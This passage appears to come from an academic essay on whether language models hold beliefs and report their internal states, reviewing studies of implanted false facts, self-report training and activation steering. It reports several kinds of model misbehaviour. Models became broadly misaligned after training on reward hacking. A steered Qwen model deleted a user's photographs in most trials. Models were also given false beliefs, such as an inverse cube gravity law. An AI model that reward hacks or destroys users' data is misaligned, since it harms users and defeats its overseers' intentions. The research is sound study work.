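The internal evidence was also mixed. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, even in models that had only read instructions and often abandoned the claims under pressure. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to find the false ones, testing them on topics left out of the training. These probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a claim this way does not prove that the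 model disbelieves it, because one probe partly responded to how ordinary a statement seemed, and the generated documents used an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

One model learned the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Marley-Payne would say that the model believes the law for one task and not for the other. In the table, the model passes part of the test of conclusions but does not clearly fit any column.

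Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap on a larger scale. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable, and the models then described it favourably. But the models still became broadly misaligned when later training taught them to reward hack. Telling models during that later training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment. If the documents had created the intended belief, one would expect it to have had the same effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations predictably but do not easily override old ones.

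Smith and colleagues add that testing for an implanted belief requires the same methods as testing for any other belief, and that the model may still be role-playing. Researchers who implant a fact know which content to look for, but not what kind of state represents it.

### Reports that share their cause with a decision

Researchers can also train a model to have known preferences and then ask it to report them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each character had random weights for five features of the options, and the training included the choices but not the weights. The models' reports of the weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Before this training, the models' reports correlated with those same weights at 0.10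 and −0.01.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations rose by a similar amount for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. Training therefore improved more than the models' memory of the training characters.

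Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a problem that these results leave open. An intervention may produce both a state and an accurate report of it without the state causing the report. They thought that inserting an unrelated concept and asking whether an insertion had occurred avoided the problem. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a model inclined to mention a concept might say yes, an insertion had occurred, just to create an opening to mention it. Lindsey reran the test with a prompt that let the model talk about a concept of its choice even if it answered no. The results were similar, which counts against this explanation.

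Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau proposed a more direct criterion in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), that the decision and the report should share computation. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices like those in the earlier study, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although they had never trained the model on reports.

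Atkinson and colleagues used these two stages to build 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but only the one built on the later stage reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to decisions, which gives a list of scores *d*, and to reports, which gives a list *s*. They compared the lists with

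similarity = (d · s) / (|d| |s|),

which is 1 if the two tasks depend on the same parts in the same proportions and 0 if the lists have nothing in common. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the others, reports also depended most on layer 38, but decisions depended most on layer 49.

Atkinson and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

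The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method cannot reliably classify a single model. A low score is also weak evidence that a model reports inaccurately, because the model might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer by a separate route. A shared cause of a model's choice and its report need not have propositional structure, since one magnitude could guide both the choice and a number in the report.

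Nobody has applied this criterion to line length. Researchers could compare the parts of Claude used to place a line break with the parts used to say which of two lines is shorter. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the models that misreported their preferences had stored them in layers too late for the mechanisms that put them into words. Claude forms its count of line length in the first two layers, so late storage is unlikely to explain a failure to report it.

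### Three confounds and their controls

Ferrara's experiment controls for several confounds at once. Other researchers had found a "pain direction" in models' activations by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama and Qwen models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The experiment does not depend on whether the models feel anything.

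Training a model to report a state may create a new belief about it, or just a new link between the state and a word. To control for this, researchers can train a model on some states and test it on others. Ferrara trained models to report six added directions, and they named these correctly on every new task. They correctly named five untrained directions in only 0 to 6 percent of trials, and Qwen called sadness "pain" every time. Training may have taught the models only a list of labels, though it may also have discouraged them from using any label outside the list. For line length, researchers could train a model to report the count and then test whether it can report the number of characters remaining. They should also repeat the other four measurements after training, in case it has given the count a wider role.

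A model may also infer its state from its own text. To test this, Ferrara removed the added direction and showed each model the answer it had written under that direction. Across 52,920 reports from the smaller models, the presence of the direction hardly ever helped them name the emotion. The text did contain clues. When unaltered models read answers written under the strongest pain direction, they identified pain in 15 to 79 percent of them, depending on the model. In line breaking, the text fully reveals the answer, because the model can count the characters again. Researchers can control for this by making the state and the text disagree. If they change the internal count from 42 to 30 and the model reports 30, the report comes from the internal count.

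Finally, a probe may read a feature that the model never uses, which is why *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* includes use among its conditions. Intervening on the feature tests whether the model uses it. Ferrara's results show that use has to be tested separately for each purpose. At the point where the models began their reports, a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98 percent accuracy, yet the reports did not reflect the difference. The pain direction did strongly affect choices. Qwen2.5-32B deleted a user's photographs instead of turning on a lamp in 80 percent of trials with the pain direction and 29 percent with the sadness direction. In the reporting experiments, Ferrara also tested random directions, scaled to disturb the output as much as the pain direction did, to check that the models were not just reacting to disruption.

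This state affects behaviour and goes unreported, as an unreported belief would, but the added direction corresponds to a concept, not to a particular proposition. Only recombination and correction could show whether the model has a belief involving the concept, and Ferrara did not test either.

### What Stich, Burge and a superficialist would accept

For Stich, the decisive results are whether the character count can serve as a premise in unrelated reasoning and whether the model can state it when asked. If the count could do both, he would have little reason to deny that it is a belief. If it could do neither, and nothing was blocking either use, it would be subdoxastic. A persistent illusion would support that conclusion, since subdoxastic states are largely isolated from inferences that start with beliefs.

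Burge would give most weight to recombination, if it involved real predication. He would want the model to deny or suppose that the line holds 42 characters and draw the right conclusions from the same state. A report from the model would not settle the question for him. A persistent illusion would be compatible with representation, because perception often stays the same even when the perceiver knows it is wrong.

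A superficialist would look at the whole pattern of what the model does, and could use Smolin and Wilder's predictive test. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes a similar approach to stated reasons. It uses 500 decision problems in five settings and four wordings to test whether a model's explanation is connected to the structure of its behaviour. For a superficialist, changing the count inside the model is useful only for finding out how the model is disposed to behave.

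Suppose the correction changes the model's answers but not the count or the line breaks. Stich and Burge would deny that the count is a belief. A superficialist might say that the model mostly believes the line holds 42 characters but lapses when it writes. They would disagree more sharply if the model used the count in every kind of reasoning and revised it in response to evidence, but could never report it. Burge could accept that count as a belief, Stich would resist unless something was blocking the report, and a superficialist would call it an in-between case.
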